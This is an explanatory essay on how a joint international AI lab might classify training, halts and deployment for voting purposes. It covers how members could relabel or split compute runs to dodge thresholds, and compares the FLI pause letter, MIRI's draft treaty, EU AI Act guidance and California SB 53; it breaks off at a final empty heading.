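# Which activities a halt stops and which count as deployment in a joint AI lab

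## How a joint AI lab would vote and what each vote controls

A joint AI lab develops frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, for the several states that own and govern it. These states would have to decide when to train a model, when to stop, and when to put the result to use. Some designers set a different voting threshold for each kind of decision, so the same level of support can be enough for one decision but not for another.

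A halt is a decision by the members to stop training for a set time or until a later vote. A deployment vote, which has the highest threshold in the lab, allows the lab to put a model to use. Anything that needs neither vote is an ordinary decision, which the members make by simple majority. Classifying an activity means deciding which of these rules, or which outright prohibition, applies to it.

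No lab of this kind operates yet. The European Future AI Lab (EFAI) comes closest. The French presidency's press release *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) presented it on 2 December 2026 as a public-private initiative. Seven countries take part, and Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) puts the private commitments at €800 million over five years. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, EFAI will work on frontier models and should start operating in the second quarter of 2027. An international oversight body would differ because it would supervise labs that others own. Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission raised that possibility in September 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

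Two older proposals go further than EFAI, and no government has built either. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), proposes a single secure facility with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Signatory states would forbid everyone else to train a model with more than a set amount of computation, and the paper suggests a limit of 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP). Researchers in the facility would start with models about as capable as existing ones and move on to stronger ones only after proving the first safe. They would abort training at signs of dangerous capabilities. If they could not prove a model safe, they would stop building and wait for new evidence. The paper sets no voting rule, so it doesn't specify a procedure for calling a halt.

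The other proposal, from the research organisation Forethought, is much more specific about votes. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is a research note with a plain-English draft treaty attached. It defines AGI, artificial general intelligence, as an AI system that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. Forethought calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the international body that set up the first global satellite communications network in the 1960s. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, and members would need the project's approval to train any model of their own above 10²⁷ FLOP. In *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), Forethought describes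 the work as unfinished and says it has no current plans to continue it.

### One model from pretraining to release

Suppose the members approve a new model. It starts as a neural network with random weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that anyone needs to run the model. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The network goes through a very large general dataset, split into small pieces called tokens, and predicts each next token. A program measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. By a common rule of thumb, this takes about six operations (FLOP) per weight per token, so a model with a trillion weights and 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The MAGIC limit is less than a hundredth of that, and Forethought's is about eight times as large.

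A halt clearly stops a pretraining run, but members could disagree about what else it stops. A lab does many small runs alongside the main one to choose settings or find bugs. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), which studies a project under the US government alone, would have a supervisory board concentrate on the largest model, where the greatest risks are likely to arise. Members who halt that model might or might not mean to stop the small runs too. Engineers can also continue pretraining a finished model on newer data, which some members could consider a new run and others maintenance.

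During a training run, the lab saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights from which training can resume. If the members vote for a halt in the third month, the lab still has the checkpoint from the second. Keeping or running that checkpoint involves no training, and a partly trained model may already be useful. A member could reasonably ask whether the halt covers the checkpoint as well as the run that produced it.

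Post-training is any training after pretraining. In fine-tuning, engineers train the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the training program shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Both methods change the weights, so both are training in the ordinary sense, and both can make a model safer. Hastings-Woodhouse counts specialised performance gains and safety features as post-training, and would have the board vote before post-training begins. Members who oppose a halt on all post-training can argue that it would leave the lab with a rawer and less predictable model, while supporters can answer that the same methods add abilities.

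In distillation, the lab runs one model and trains another on its outputs, so that the second acquires some of the first's abilities. The first model's weights don't change. The wording of the rules determines whether this counts as using the first model, training the second, or both.

Next the lab tests the model. Testing relies on inference, which means running a trained model to produce outputs without changing its weights. Inference takes far less compute than training, at roughly two operations per weight per token, but the lab can use much more by letting the model reason for longer or by collecting many attempts at a problem and keeping the best. This is called inference scaling, and it improves results without changing the model, so a halt that covers only changes to weights would not stop it. Evaluators also learn most from realistic tasks, and a test in which a model works on a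 real research problem for a week may produce a real research result for the lab.

Internal use means that the lab's own staff or systems use the model, without release to anyone outside. Staff might have it write code, run experiments or help design its successor. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that at this stage outsiders could steal the weights, developers could misuse the model, and the model could speed up AI research beyond the point where people can monitor it. She would require a board supermajority before internal use starts, and the board could approve some purposes and refuse others. The board would vote again before the model got access to more systems, data or computation. Another designer could treat internal use as research and leave these decisions to the lab's managers.

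The last step is release. The lab can offer access through an API, which lets outsiders send requests while the weights stay on the lab's machines, or it can publish the weights. Once the weights are published, anyone with a copy can run or retrain the model, and nobody can recall it. Either form of public release is deployment on any sensible reading. Access for a member government is harder to classify because the government is both an outside customer and one of the lab's owners.

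### Why halting takes fewer votes than deploying

Designers make halting easier than deploying mainly because members who halt a harmless run lose time and money but can resume from a checkpoint, while members who deploy a dangerous model may be unable to undo the damage. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff stop a training run at once, and would require more senior approval the longer the pause lasts. Resuming training or starting internal use would take a supermajority. Halts may also need to be fast. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that creates no lab, would let a director-general change limits on training immediately where waiting would endanger security, though any member of the executive council could veto the change. High thresholds for approval also secure wider consent.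 *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), on building agreed rules into AI chips, suggests that a veto for every approver could be desirable because AI development affects all of humanity. High thresholds also help with recruitment, since states join more readily when others cannot easily exploit them, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*, which lists slow decisions as a drawback of unanimity. However, easy halts can be abused. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that staff could use a false safety concern to sabotage the project, and a minority of states could do the same to win concessions on another issue.

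### An example charter

This section uses an invented charter so that votes can be counted. Under the charter, nine states belong to the lab and each has one vote. The thresholds are as follows.

| Decision | Votes needed | Members who can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 4 | 6 |
| Ordinary decision | 5 | 5 |
| Deployment | 7 | 3 |

This is an illustration, and no government or researcher has proposed these exact numbers. The nine founders come from Forethought's plan, but equal votes are a simplification, and the United States would be unlikely to accept them.

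Four members can stop training even when the other five want to continue. A halt has to override an ordinary decision, or the five could vote to resume. Three members can block a deployment that the other six support. An activity with five or six supporters would therefore pass as an ordinary decision but not as a deployment, which gives its supporters a reason not to call it a deployment.

### The votes in Forethought's plan

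Forethought ties votes to equity, the share of the project that each participant owns. The United States gets 52% and the "other founding members" get 15%. Another 10% goes to countries in good standing (broadly, those that refrain from unapproved frontier training and from attacks on members), and 23% is for sale to non-founding members. These figures add up to 100%, so the 15% must be the total for all eight other founding members. If they split it equally, each would hold just under 2%.

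A simple majority settles most questions, and the United States has one by itself. Major decisions need two-thirds of the vote. In the draft treaty, these include when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, which company gets the development contract, what constraints apply to the model's values, and whether to amend the treaty. Forethought says it aims to give other countries real influence over a small number of decisions while the United States runs the project from day to day. The allies' voting power therefore depends almost entirely on which decisions need two-thirds.

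Whether the United States can reach two-thirds alone also depends on who votes. Companies can buy equity but get no votes. Forethought lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members but not for non-members, so presumably the 10% for countries in good standing carries no votes either. If so, only the founders' 67 points would count until a non-founding country buys in. The United States would hold 52 of those 67 points, about 78%, which is more than two-thirds.

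| Whose shares vote | Total points | US share | Extra points the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% | None |
| Founders and all countries in good standing | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Founders and non-founding countries holding the full 23% | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| Every share | 100 | 52% | 14.7 |

The United States keeps its two-thirds of the vote as long as everyone else's voting shares total 26 points or fewer. The other founders have 15, so the United States would lose its two-thirds if non-founding countries bought more than 11 of the 23 points on sale. Forethought would sell that equity in stages, so the United States would start above two-thirds, and would stay there if companies bought most of the stock. If every share carried a vote instead, the United States and the eight other founders together would have 67 points, just above the required 66.7. Forethought's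 *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the original Intelsat avoided this dependence on who buys the stock by requiring a further 12.5% of votes on top of the US share for important decisions.

In Forethought's summary, a major decision also requires agreement from two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. The United States would need five allies, and any four founders could block a deployment however little equity they held. The draft treaty in the appendix omits this requirement and requires only two-thirds of the vote share. The omission looks like an oversight, since Forethought says the voting rule places meaningful constraints on US power, and the rule would place none if only founders voted and the second requirement were missing. States that signed the appendix as it stands would be bound by the weaker version.

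The plan also has physical safeguards, which Forethought offers as protection against a US takeover of the project. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the weights and split the key among the founders, so that unlocking a model would take two-thirds of them. That could partly replace the missing test, but only while the weights remain locked, and the lab has to unlock them to train or run the model. Leaders of all the founding members would also have access to kill switches in the data centres. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the note, the author doubts that the United States would accept these safeguards and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy them.

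Forethought's list of major decisions contains no vote to halt training, and a kill switch is a poor substitute because it cuts off training, testing and use all at once. The list may be incomplete, since Forethought introduces it with "include", but as written it makes a pause an ordinary decision. The United States could then order or refuse a pause alone, and the eight allies could not impose one even if they all agreed. The allies' one chance to provide for a halt is through a responsible scaling policy, a set of rules that ties each step in development to safety conditions. The members would adopt the policy by supermajority and could write conditions for a halt into it.

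Forethought does not define "deploy". The draft treaty defines "safe", "secure", "beneficial" and "AGI", and provides for an expert committee to decide, if necessary, when a system has become AGI, but it has no similar provision for deciding when a model has been deployed. Weight release is a separate item on the list, so deployment presumably includes something short of it, such as public access through an API. It is much less clear whether a contractor's internal use counts. If the project hired OpenAI, for instance, and OpenAI's engineers used an unreleased model to write the code for its successor, the members could call that deployment or an ordinary part of development. If they called it development, 52% of the equity would be enough to approve it.

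## Why members gain by relabelling an activity

The dispute over a contractor's internal use could arise for any activity that might fall under either of two voting rules, because a member that expects to lose under one rule has a reason to argue for the other. Reclassification means relabelling or reshaping an activity so that an easier rule applies to it. The nine-member charter has no procedure for classifying an activity, so to count what members gain, suppose for now that a simple majority of five can do it.

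### Three votes under the example charter

Suppose the lab has finished a model, and six members want their health ministries to use it for drug research. The other three think it is too easy to misuse. Deployment needs seven votes, so the six lose. They then propose an "extended test", in which the same ministries use the model for a year and the lab's evaluators study the results. A test is an ordinary decision, so it passes six to three, and the ministries do the drug research that the six could not get approved as a deployment. The new label is at least partly true, since evaluators would learn a lot from a year of realistic use.

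Halts have the same weakness. Four members are enough to halt a pretraining run, but the other five can then vote to call the rest of the run an evaluation of how the model's abilities grow with more data. The run continues because the halt covers only training. This label has some basis too, because evaluators sometimes train a model further to find out what abilities someone who stole it could bring out. The charter was supposed to require six members to prevent a halt, but relabelling lets five do it. A halt therefore needs five supporters in practice, the same as an ordinary decision.

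Opponents of an activity can abuse labels too. Suppose six members want the lab's staff to use the model to find bugs in the lab's own software, which the members have always treated as an ordinary decision. If the other three can get this use counted as deployment, six votes will no longer be enough to approve it. The three would lose a vote on the label, so they would need another way to change it, such as a clause that treats doubtful cases as deployment or a legal adviser who agrees with them. They could then hold up routine work until the six gave way on something unrelated. Four members could do much the same with a halt by calling ordinary tests "training".

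| Activity | For and against | Result under the original label | Result under the new label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministries use the model | 6 to 3 | Deployment: fails, needs 7 | Extended test: passes, needs 5 |
| A pretraining run continues | 5 to 4 | Training: stops, as 4 can halt it | Evaluation: continues, needs 5 |
| Staff use the model to find bugs | 6 to 3 | Ordinary decision: passes, needs 5 | Deployment: fails, needs 7 |

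The label matters only when five or six members support a use, or exactly four support a halt. These are also the only vote counts at which the charter gives a different result from simple majority voting on everything. So if five members can settle labels, the special thresholds have no effect on any activity whose label is open to argument. Letting a minority settle labels would protect the thresholds but make the bug-finding veto easy.

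### Four ways to reclassify an activity

The ministries' "test" and the "evaluation" run are examples of renaming, in which the same work gets a different name. Renaming takes almost no effort, but it tends to cause an open argument if the other members know what the lab is doing.

Splitting means dividing an activity into parts that each fall below a threshold. Suppose the charter defines training as any run above 10²⁵ FLOP. A run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of the trillion-weight example earlier, is twelve times the limit. Engineers could split it into 13 runs of about 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, each starting from the previous run's checkpoint, and finish with practically the same model. Limits on time or users have the same problem. A 90-day limit on tests achieves little if the lab can begin a new test on day 91. To detect splitting, the other members would need records of every part and a reason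 to add them up.

A member can also move an activity to another actor. A halt that binds the lab doesn't automatically bind its owners or contractors, so a state could copy a checkpoint to a national data centre and continue training there. Forethought's limit on members' own training would not prevent a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, since members need approval only above 10²⁷ FLOP. The lab could also pay a company to fine-tune the model and take back the result.

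The last method is to stretch a carve-out, a stated exception to the general rule. Suppose a halt exempts safety research. Reinforcement learning that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests clearly qualifies, and so, arguably, does reinforcement learning that teaches it to find security flaws in the lab's own servers, although this also makes the model better at hacking. If each new project differs only slightly from the last one managers approved, the carve-out can become much wider without a vote.

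A lab could combine these methods, for instance by splitting a run into 13 parts and calling each part safety research. Members can also relabel an activity in good faith. Those who sincerely think that a year in the ministries is a test would make the same proposal and cast the same votes as members who only wanted to avoid the deployment vote.

### Jupille's theory and the European evidence

The European Union (EU) has had this problem for decades. Every EU law needs a legal basis, the treaty article under which the institutions adopt it. The legal basis determines the voting rule and how much influence each institution has, namely the European Commission, which proposes laws, the elected European Parliament, and the Council, where the governments of the member states vote. A law on pesticides, for example, could plausibly fall under the treaty articles on farming, the environment or the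 single market.

The political scientist Joseph Jupille argues in *Procedural Politics* (2004) that institutions fight over procedure when they have both an opportunity and an incentive. He assumes that each institution wants as much influence as it can get. The opportunity is what he calls jurisdictional ambiguity, where an issue fits the rules so poorly that more than one procedure is available. The incentive is the influence an institution would gain from a different procedure, minus what it would lose by fighting. The extended test meets both conditions, because its label is arguable and the six members win where they otherwise could not.

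The theory also predicts that institutions fighting over a procedure will describe an issue in whatever way brings it closer to the procedure they prefer, and will ally with others who prefer the same one. It predicts that these disputes will slow lawmaking and make governments more likely to change the disputed procedures when they next revise the treaties.

To test this, Jupille first had to establish which procedures each institution preferred. Häge (2006), in *Book Review*, describes how Jupille modelled the nine most common legislative procedures and ranked them for each institution, breaking ties with extra assumptions, for example that the Parliament prefers more participation to less. In the chapter *Patterns*, Jupille defines a dispute as a disagreement between two or more actors over which procedure to use for a law, and tests the theory on an original dataset for 1987 to 1997.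 His main test used a form of logistic regression suited to rare events to estimate how ambiguity and the possible gain in influence affect the chance of a dispute. The results supported the theory on both. Disputes were also associated with slower lawmaking and later changes of procedure in the treaties.

Jupille then traced five disputes in detail. Three were over environmental policy, where he expected the most conflict, and two were over agriculture, where he expected the least. The disputes fitted every prediction except the one about alliances, which failed in one agricultural case. Farrell (2006), in *Joseph Jupille on Procedural Politics in the EU*, describes an example that closely resembles renaming. The Commission and the Parliament wanted a law's preamble to stress the environment. Then a treaty change gave them more power over single-market laws, and they switched to wording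 about the market. The preamble had no practical effect on the law, but it could influence which procedure the European Court of Justice considered correct.

Some of these results are stronger than others. Häge objects that the sources of the datasets are unclear and that the analysis of disputes doesn't account for differences between years or policy areas. The finding about delay uses only laws that passed, so it leaves out proposals that failed because of a dispute. Häge also finds it odd that governments would seek influence in everyday disputes and then, in treaty negotiations, reward the Parliament's complaints with more power. He still accepts the book's overall conclusion.

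The theory also did well when Ovádek (2021) tested it again in *Procedural Politics Revisited*, using 20 years of new evidence from cases in which institutions or member states challenged a law's legal basis in court. Ovádek explains the method in a blog post for the Journal of Common Market Studies, *Fights over European Union competences are dominated by ambiguity and self-interest*. To measure incentives, Ovádek ranked procedures by the power they give the Commission and the Parliament, then compared the procedure first proposed for each law with the one finally used. To measure ambiguity, Ovádek counted how many treaty articles each law's text overlapped with. Stronger incentives and greater ambiguity both raised the chance of a challenge. A challenge was very likely when the Commission and the Parliament were very unhappy with a change of procedure, and the chance was close to zero when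 they were satisfied.

Disputes also became more common after most treaty changes, probably because new rules create new ambiguities. By 2021 Ovádek thought they were dying down, but the later book *Contested Competences in the European Union* (Ovádek, 2025) describes recurring disputes as a stable feature of EU government, with only limited and selective oversight by the court. Every rule in a joint lab's charter would be new at the start, so disputes would probably be most common in the lab's early years.

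Jupille argues in *Theorizing Procedural Politics* that the theory applies to institutions in general. Farrell is more cautious because the EU is unusual in tying its procedures to subject matter, and he expects other systems to have different versions of the problem. A lab with separate thresholds for training, testing and deployment would share this feature, so the EU is a better comparison for such a lab than for most international organisations.

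The EU and a joint lab still differ greatly. Farrell notes that Jupille's model explains the Council's behaviour much less well than the Commission's or the Parliament's. The Council is made up of governments, as is a joint lab's membership, so the evidence is weakest for the actors who matter most here. A state's preferences might also be less stable than the Parliament's. A government that relies on a low halt threshold this year could be among the five who want to continue next year, so it might hesitate to set a precedent that others could use against it.

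Secrecy is probably the biggest difference between the EU and a joint lab. In the EU, an institution that loses influence can read the law and see which treaty article it cites. A lab would keep much of its work secret from the public and perhaps from some of its own members, so a state might never learn that the run it voted to halt had continued under the label of an evaluation. Data on public disputes can't be used to estimate how often that would happen. The EU evidence is also mostly about renaming, so it is of little use for predicting how often members would split a training run or move it to another data centre.

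### Precise rules and broad standards

Clearer definitions would reduce ambiguity, but they take work to write and create new ways to get round a vote. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyses the choice between rules and standards in terms of cost. A rule's content is set before anyone acts, while a standard's content is decided afterwards, when someone with authority applies it to what a person did. In a lab charter, "training is any run above 10²⁵ FLOP" would be a rule, and "training is any activity that substantially increases what a model can do" a standard.

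Rules usually take more work to create than standards, because the drafters have to work out the answers in advance, but they take less work to use, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges them later. A rule is therefore more worthwhile when the same question comes up often. People are also more likely to follow a law when they can easily find out what it requires, and a lab manager could check a FLOP limit without asking a lawyer. Kaplow (2012) stresses in *General Characteristics of Rules* that precision is a separate issue. For instance, a ban on any change to any model's weights would be a rule, but a very crude one.

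Rules can also cover too much or too little. The FLOP limit would stop a large but harmless run and permit a small one that taught a model to design pathogens. Because the limit is known, engineers can also plan their work to stay just below it, as with the 13 short runs. A standard would make that harder, since whoever applied it could treat all 13 as one. But whoever applied it would also have more power, and would often depend on the lab's own staff for the facts. If a simple majority could apply the standard, the five members who wanted to continue the run could decide that it didn't increase the model's abilities "substantially".

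The extended test raises similar difficulties. A rule that nobody outside the lab may see a test's outputs would prevent the ministries from using the model as planned, though they might send their scientists to work at the lab as temporary staff. A standard could define a test as use whose main purpose is to learn about the model. The six would say that this was their main purpose, the three would say it was drug research, and the six would win by a simple majority.

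Rapid technical change weakens a fixed rule every year. Suppose that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. A model that takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the members sign the charter would take 4 × 10²⁵ a year later, about 1.3 × 10²⁵ after two years and 4.4 × 10²⁴ after three. After three years, the lab could therefore train an equally capable model in a single run below the 10²⁵ limit, without splitting anything. The members could lower the limit, but they would have to keep rewriting the rule. If lowering it were an ordinary decision, the five who wanted to keep training could also refuse to lower it.

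A standard based on abilities would not go out of date in this way, and it would cover training methods invented after the members wrote it. But it could also cover too much, since four members could use it to argue that a halt on training also forbids inference scaling, such as letting a finished model reason for longer. The standard is also hard to apply in advance, because engineers often can't tell how much a run will improve a model until they have done it. By the time the members could judge whether the run counted as training, the lab would already have the new weights.

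## How draft agreements and laws define training

Draft pause agreements and safety laws mostly define what they cover by a rule, usually a threshold in FLOP. Some count each training run separately, while others add up all the compute ever used on a model. A lab could do much more during a halt under the first method.

### The 2023 pause letter

The best-known call for a halt, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), set no numerical threshold for the training it covered. The letter, which has more than 31,000 signatures, asked all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute, a think tank that works on the risks of powerful technologies, wanted the pause to be public and verifiable. If the labs didn't act quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

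"Pause Giant AI Experiments", the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, called for a pause in training AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4" but defined neither "training" nor "more powerful". The second term is ambiguous because one model can be better than another at programming and worse at biology. The institute also wrote that it didn't want to pause AI development in general, and it urged labs to make existing systems safer, more accurate and more transparent. Much of that work is post-training, which can also make a model more powerful. A lab that was fine-tuning GPT-4 to outperform the original could have cited the letter as a reason either to stop or to continue.

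Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) described the pause as covering models "larger than GPT-4". Size is a different test from power, since a small model with better training data can outperform a large one. The institute explained "more powerful" by saying that most researchers consider the total computation in a training run a good proxy, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, but it didn't suggest a figure. It said people could go on using systems already on the market. Fortune (2023) noted that the letter also didn't say how anyone would verify the pause.

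The letter's vague wording probably did little harm in a public appeal, and may have made it easier for people with different views to sign. In a joint lab's charter, the same wording would leave room for disputes about whether most post-training counts as training.

### Definitions and limits in the MIRI draft

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival, published a draft treaty with much more exact wording. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would hold back AI development worldwide, possibly for decades. It defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters (its weights and similar values) by gradient-based or other search or learning methods. The definition lists pretraining, fine-tuning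 and reinforcement learning, as well as less obvious cases such as large searches for good settings if they update the parameters.

The treaty separates pretraining from post-training in the usual way, with pretraining coming before any adaptation to a particular task or field. If an AI existed before the treaty took effect, all training of it counts as post-training, whatever method the lab uses. The treaty then sets three limits, which combine as follows.

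| Computation in one run | Pretraining a new model | Post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free | Free |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Banned |

10²² FLOP is enough to train the trillion-weight model in the earlier example on about 1.7 billion tokens, and 10²³ FLOP is enough for about 17 billion. The model's original pretraining run used 120 times the treaty's upper limit.

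A state seeking approval must send the treaty's technical body the training code, the data and an estimate of the computation before the run starts. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both agree in writing. They also check that the run uses only techniques from an approved list. If the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour during the run, the technical body can pause that run or a whole class of runs. The treaty counts either the raw number of operations or the equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so labs can't lower their computation count by using a less precise number format.

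The line between pretraining and post-training is less clear than the table suggests. Suppose a lab pretrains a new model and, before fine-tuning it, trains it on another batch of general data. The second run looks like post-training, which has a limit of 10²³ FLOP, because it comes after the first. But the lab could argue that pretraining hasn't ended, since it hasn't adapted the model to any task, and claim the pretraining limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which is ten times higher. This dispute can't arise for models older than the treaty, because all further training on them counts as post-training.

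MIRI's commentary explains that the lower limit is meant to let governments prevent large modifications to older models, many of which exceed 10²⁴ FLOP and have public weights, so nobody can stop people from using them. The definition also covers the post-training of new models.

The MIRI draft does not define training to include methods that leave a model's parameters unchanged, such as writing better prompts or inference scaling. A lab could therefore let an existing model reason for a week without asking permission. However, a separate article restricts research that would significantly improve general-purpose AI. MIRI's commentary applies this to better algorithms for inference as well as training, so a lab might not be allowed to develop a better inference method.

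### Ten runs just below the limit

Suppose a lab wants to give its trillion-weight model 9 × 10²³ FLOP of post-training, which is nine times the limit of 10²³. It plans ten runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP, each on 15 billion tokens and each starting from the previous run's checkpoint, so no single run exceeds the limit.

The MIRI draft bans "any post-training run" above the limit but has no rule for combining runs, either in its definitions or in its article on training. However, the commentary describes the limits in terms of the total operations used to train an AI, which suggests that the runs should be added together. An opponent could also argue that ten linked runs are one "computational process". The lab would answer that each run has its own data, start and finish.

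The ten runs would still need approval, because each is well above 10²² FLOP. The inspectors would see ten similar requests for the same model, and either the American or the Chinese inspectors could refuse the second request. The treaty also restricts research on training methods designed to evade its limits, and that restriction might cover a deliberate plan to split a run. The protection depends on people who can notice the pattern and are free to refuse, so the same wording would provide much less protection in a joint lab whose managers approved each run as routine.

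If the lab used just over 90 runs, each slightly below 10²² FLOP, it wouldn't have to report any of them, but it would have to avoid attention from the monitors at its data centre. Outside a monitored site, the treaty allows at most the equivalent of 16 H100s (high-end AI chips in 2025) and bans splitting up larger clusters to get around this limit. MIRI estimates that those chips would need about a week for each run, so 90 runs would take about 21 months.

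### Adding up computation in the EU and California

European and Californian rules avoid the splitting problem by counting the computation used over a model's life. Both use this total to decide which developers have extra duties, such as assessing risks and publishing safety information, but neither stops anyone from training.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which computation counts toward that total. They don't bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of its large pretraining run, and anything the developer later does to the model, or has others do, is part of the same model. The ten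 runs would therefore add 9 × 10²³ FLOP to the total, and a contractor's fine-tuning would count too.

As a general rule, developers should count all computation that contributes to a model's abilities, which can include inference. If a lab trains a model on synthetic data, meaning data that another model generated, it must count the computation used to generate the data unless the data is publicly accessible. It must also count the computation used to generate data it discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten counts the computation for all 100.

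Counting the compute used to generate training data can greatly increase the total. Suppose the trillion-weight model writes 10 trillion tokens, the lab keeps the best trillion, and it trains a new model with 50 billion weights on them. The training takes about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Generating the text takes about 2 × 10²⁵, nearly 70 times as much, and puts the small model over the EU threshold. Under the MIRI draft, the lab would probably count only the 3 × 10²³, because generating text doesn't optimise any parameters, and the model would stay below the threshold for the ban.

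When the Commission counts the computation used to train a smaller model, it leaves out what was used to train the larger one, even if the smaller model was distilled from it. It also leaves out evaluations, attempts to provoke harmful behaviour for testing, separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning, and failed experiments that only informed the engineers. Estimates may be off by up to 30%, so a developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the 10²⁵ threshold.

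An unconnected company or government that modifies the model takes on a developer's duties only if it significantly changes the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the European Commission sets the threshold at more than a third of the original training computation. For the trillion-weight model, a third is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 400 times MIRI's limit on post-training. The Commission chose a proportion because larger models take more computation to train on the same data, and it admits that few modifications reach a third at present. In a joint lab, a test like this would let a member state take a copy home and train it heavily without the result being treated as a new model.

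California's *Senate Bill No. 53*, signed into law in September 2025, is shorter. It defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". A lab that pretrained a model with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations and later added 10²⁵ would cross the threshold. The law doesn't mention synthetic data. It also covers developers who have started a run and intend to use that much computation, so a lab can't claim that a half-trained model is still too small. But the threshold applies to each developer separately, so several members who each did part of the training might all stay below 10²⁶.

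Some of these numbers may change. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* appeared again in conference proceedings in 2026, with its limits of 10²² and 10²⁴ unchanged. At the start of May 2026, the official download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) listed only the July 2025 text. California's Department of Technology must advise lawmakers on adjusting the scope of the state's law as the technology develops, according to a bill analysis for the legislature.

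### Four activities at the start of a halt

Suppose a halt begins while a joint lab has a finished trillion-weight model and is halfway through training a successor, which will take 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. Engineers also want to continue pretraining the finished model on 2 trillion tokens of recent text, fine-tune it on a billion tokens of legal documents, and fine-tune it on 10 billion tokens of examples that teach it to refuse dangerous requests. The table applies each text to these plans. For the pause letter, it replaces GPT-4 with the lab's finished model. The last two columns show only what counts towards a model's total training compute, since neither the EU nor California would stop the work.

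| Activity and remaining FLOP | Pause letter | MIRI draft | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successor, half trained: 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Stops | Stops | Whole planned run counts | Whole planned run counts |
| Continued pretraining: 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Unclear | Banned | Counts | Counts |
| Legal fine-tune: 6 × 10²¹ | Probably continues | Continues, no report | Counts | Counts |
| Safety fine-tune: 6 × 10²² | Continues | Needs approval | Counts | Counts |

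The successor is the easiest case, because the letter calls for an immediate pause and the MIRI draft makes no exception for a run in progress. A state that discovers a run above the limits must halt it and needs the technical body's approval to resume. Smaller runs are harder to classify. Suppose a run of 8 × 10²³ FLOP has 3 × 10²³ left when the treaty takes effect. If the unfinished network is a new model, the run is below 10²⁴ FLOP and inspectors can approve it. If the network is already "an AI created before" the treaty, the remaining training counts as post-training and is three times the 10²³ limit.

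The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Developers who were then training a model with systemic risk had two weeks to notify the European Commission and could continue training. Those with models already on the market had until August 2027 to comply. This transition is reasonable for reporting duties, but a halt with the same transition would let the lab finish training the successor.

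The texts differ most on continued pretraining. Under the pause letter, a lab could accurately describe it as either improving an existing system or training a more powerful one. MIRI's limits are based on the amount of compute, and 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP exceeds them under either description.

The two fine-tunes show the drawback of relying on size. Under the MIRI draft, the safety fine-tune needs approval because it is large, while the legal one does not. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens of virology papers would not need approval either. The technical body can exempt activities, even runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, but the draft's examples include safety evaluations, not safety training. The lab would have to persuade the treaty's director-general that its fine-tuning was safe enough to exempt.

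The EU and Californian counting methods would catch the ten split runs, but members would learn little from the totals during a halt, because the finished model is already above both thresholds and another 9 × 10²³ FLOP would raise its total by less than 1%. A charter that used this method would need to start a new count on the day the halt began and limit how much the lab could add. A charter that used the Commission's broad idea of a model and halted everything in a model's lifecycle would stop the safety fine-tune and even ordinary use, but would still allow small experiments before the large pretraining run.

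### The case against compute thresholds

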